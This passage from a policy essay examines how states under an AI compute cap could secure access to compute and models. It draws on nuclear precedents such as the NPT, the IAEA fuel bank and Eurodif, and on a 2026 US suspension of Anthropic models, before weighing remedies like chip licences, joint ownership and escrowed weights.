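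Having two suppliers helps a little. If only one withdrew access, the smaller holder would keep 26.9 units, equal to 70 per cent of that supplier's compute and 78 per cent of the other's.

The three states could also reach 89 per cent without lending, by setting their quotas at 34.6, 34.6 and 30.8 units. Each state would have as much compute to use as it would with lending, and the only difference would be who controlled 7.7 units of it. A larger holder might well prefer to lend because it could take the chips back in a crisis, much faster than Article XIX could have been undone. The smaller holder should value the loan less for the same reason.

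### The promise of nuclear power

The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It let five states keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promised not to acquire them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the use of nuclear power as a kind of compensation for the states without weapons.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's inalienable right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also promise to help one another as fully as possible with equipment, materials and information, taking into account the needs of developing countries. This general duty does not oblige any particular government to sell a reactor, at any price or by any date.

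Article V made a more specific promise, that states without nuclear weapons would get cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Some engineers then hoped to use these explosions for jobs like digging canals, but the idea proved impractical, so those states received nothing from it.

Some countries gained a great deal from civil nuclear trade. South Korea dropped its weapons programme under American pressure. It bought American, Canadian and French reactors, learned to build its own, and later sold four to the United Arab Emirates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also runs the technical projects that Dennis and colleagues give as a model for sharing AI expertise. Many of these projects concern medicine, farming and safety. The projects depend heavily on voluntary contributions, and developing countries have long complained that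 this funding is unreliable.

Their more serious complaint is about export controls. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common limits, especially on equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Many developing countries saw this as the sellers narrowing Article IV without asking the buyers. The group made its position harder to defend in 2008, when it exempted India from its main rule. The exemption let India, which had built weapons outside the treaty, buy much of what other states had given up weapons to obtain.

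In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. In 1978 Congress passed a law against nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and American deliveries ended. France took over the supply in the early 1980s. India had no rights under Article IV, but the episode showed importers that a new law in the supplier's country could override an old contract.

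The IAEA set up a fuel bank for a state in that position. Since 2019 the bank has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to load one large reactor. Donors paid roughly $150 million for the project, including $50 million backed by the investor Warren Buffett. A member can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply fails, it cannot find another seller, and it has kept to the inspection rules. The agency's director general decides whether a member meets these conditions, so a supplier that has cut off a customer cannot also block the replacement fuel.

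No state drew on the fuel bank in its first years. The bank was still useful if it made cutting off a country's fuel seem less worthwhile, though one reactor load would not protect a country with dozens of reactors.

An equivalent for compute would be harder to run. Uranium keeps for decades, and a reactor can keep running for a year or more after its last delivery, which gives its owner time to find another supplier. Nobody can store computing time, and chips would be out of date after a few years on a shelf. A bank would therefore have to keep replacing its chips or lend them out, and the quota rules would have to specify whose quota they counted against in the meantime.

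Nuclear suppliers can also use enrichment levels to distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons generally need about 90 per cent. Scher notes that AI has no similar dividing line, because a more powerful system is usually both more useful and more dangerous.

### Plans for sharing compute and models

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to help poorer countries and don't depend on a compute cap. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres, partly funded by development banks, with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. Contracts would protect users' data and model weights, so that a centre could not exploit its customers. At a summit in India in February 2026, a speaker outlined "Maitri", a proposed platform for sharing AI resources among countries. Digital Watch's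 *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that India aims to provide more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure.

Cost is an obstacle for these countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a month of moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly. A subsidy would help these countries but would matter much less to China, which can pay for what it uses and objects to being second.

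A few proposals look more like bargains. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford, combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities, much as the nuclear treaty did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a joint project in which participating states would train a model in a cluster secure enough to resist government spies. Users could then reach the model through an API, or the project could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each state, which would adapt it and serve users there. A state with a local copy would not depend on a foreign data centre for daily use.

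Dennis and colleagues come closest to proposing compensation for a rival. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer other powers restricted, conditional access to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They warn that sharing with competitors would be politically harder and less secure than sharing with poorer countries. They also see a danger for the recipient, because a government that controls a benefit can threaten to withdraw it to win concessions on other issues.

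Rich countries have a poor record of sharing money. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 did so in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. A promise to share AI revenue would face the same pressure from voters as foreign aid does. An agreement could make the promise firmer by giving the state with the smaller quota shares in AI companies, though a hostile government could freeze those too.

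T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tanks that advise the G7, deals most directly with the withdrawal of access. It calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can restrict it. Its remedies include binding access rights, continuity clauses in contracts, and jointly governed infrastructure.

States can get some access without a treaty, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this as a way of spreading power beyond a few countries and companies. A state keeps any model it has already downloaded, which limits its losses if a supplier cuts off access. But free models also reduce what the holder of a larger quota can ask in return for access, since an access right is worth only the difference between the supplier's best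 model and the best free one.

That difference is likely to consist of the abilities governments worry about most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that, for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The case is much less clear for stronger models, which are the ones a state with a smaller quota would most want in return for giving up compute.

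### What happened to access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. Its eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners found over 10,000 serious flaws, and that on 2 June the company began adding about 150 organisations.

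This was a cautious way to release a model with unusual hacking ability. It also meant a private company decided whose banks and power grids got help first, and no foreign government was entitled to a place on the list.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a more restricted one. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans, the same day. The government was worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. Its older models stayed available.

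European politicians saw the suspension as a warning about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight" (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the model. The French AI and Digital Council called the suspension a "kill switch" and recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order.

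Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disputes the claim that Washington was aiming at Europe. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, and that export control was the only quick legal tool they had. That tool applies to foreigners, but Anthropic could not practically serve Americans alone. He is probably right about the motive, but a state relying on access would still have lost it through one government's decision and, by the accounts he cites, after a ninety-minute ultimatum.

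Access returned in an order that favoured Americans. About 100 US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the American firms Dragos and Cisco had kept the earlier preview throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls.

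A treaty right of access would have made such a cut-off a breach only if the treaty had no national security exception. The larger holders would almost certainly demand one, and a dangerous flaw in a model is a fair reason to invoke it. A workable clause might let the supplier suspend a model at once, but require it to show its evidence to a joint panel within days and provide the nearest safe model in the meantime. In June, Anthropic's older models could have served as the substitute.

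China's draft export controls of October 2026 list 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne. They cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They also exempt technology that is already public. China would thus allow online access, which it can end at any time, while controlling overseas deployment, which is hard to reverse. If the United States took the same view in quota talks, a state with a smaller quota could expect a generous offer of online access and very little else.

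### Making access harder to withdraw

The larger holders could place the reserved chips in the smaller holder's own country. If they later tried to end the arrangement, the host could seize the chips and keep using them. If each larger holder had lent 10 per cent of its quota, the host would then have 30.8 units and each lender 34.6. Prudent lenders would count those chips as the host's from the beginning, so a nominal 5:5:3 cap would in effect be 4.5:4.5:4.

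Scher and colleagues would confine all large clusters to monitored facilities. The lenders would then know about a seizure immediately, but inspectors could not stop the host's police from taking the building. The lenders could instead use chips that stop working unless someone renews a digital licence, as Aarne and Petrie propose. That would restore the lenders' power to cut the host off, which would protect the cap.

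The parties could compromise on the length of the licence. If it ran for six months, the smaller holder would keep its extra compute for up to six months after a dispute began, as a reactor keeps running on the fuel already inside it. But the lenders would have to accept a looser cap for that period, and the smaller holder could use the chips against them. A one-month licence might be long enough to stop a lender from threatening a sudden cut-off, but too short for the smaller holder to find another source of compute.

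Joint ownership would give a state with a smaller quota a vote over shared compute instead of more compute of its own. European countries share supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body that began adapting its machines for AI training after a 2024 change to its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites EuroHPC as evidence that large-scale public compute is practical, but notes that its users do not govern it. EuroHPC's members are also close political partners, unlike rivals negotiating compute quotas.

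Iran's experience with nuclear fuel is less encouraging, because its shares in a foreign enrichment company were worth much less than control of the plant. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in southern France. After the 1979 revolution the two countries disputed the contract and the money, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

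A jointly owned data centre in a neutral country, like the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, would be safer for the smaller holder. If switching off any owner's share required every owner's consent, a larger holder could not do it alone. But an owner that was breaking its quota at home could then veto its own punishment. Letting an outside official decide, as the IAEA's director general does for fuel, would avoid this deadlock if all three states trusted that official to judge a dispute between them.

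Storing a model's weights with a neutral keeper would be the cheapest safeguard and the hardest to reverse. The keeper could hold an encrypted copy of an agreed model and release it if the supplier cut off online access. Because a quota counts chips and not trained models, the copy could give the smaller holder the benefit of a 150-day training run without using any of its allowance. But the recipient might adapt the model for military work or remove its built-in safeguards, and if the weights leaked, countries outside the agreement would gain a model they lacked the compute to train. Dennis and colleagues warn that some capabilities become practically impossible to recall once developers have distributed them widely.

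The keeper could reduce that danger by holding a model a generation behind the supplier's best, which would be good enough for hospitals and offices but less useful to an attacker. In a cut-off, the smaller holder would still have to run the model on its own chips, and serving its economy would take 19.2 of its 23.1 units. It would avoid an economic emergency but have only 3.9 units left for everything else, including research and defence. A state that feared a cut-off would therefore do better to hold out for a larger quota.
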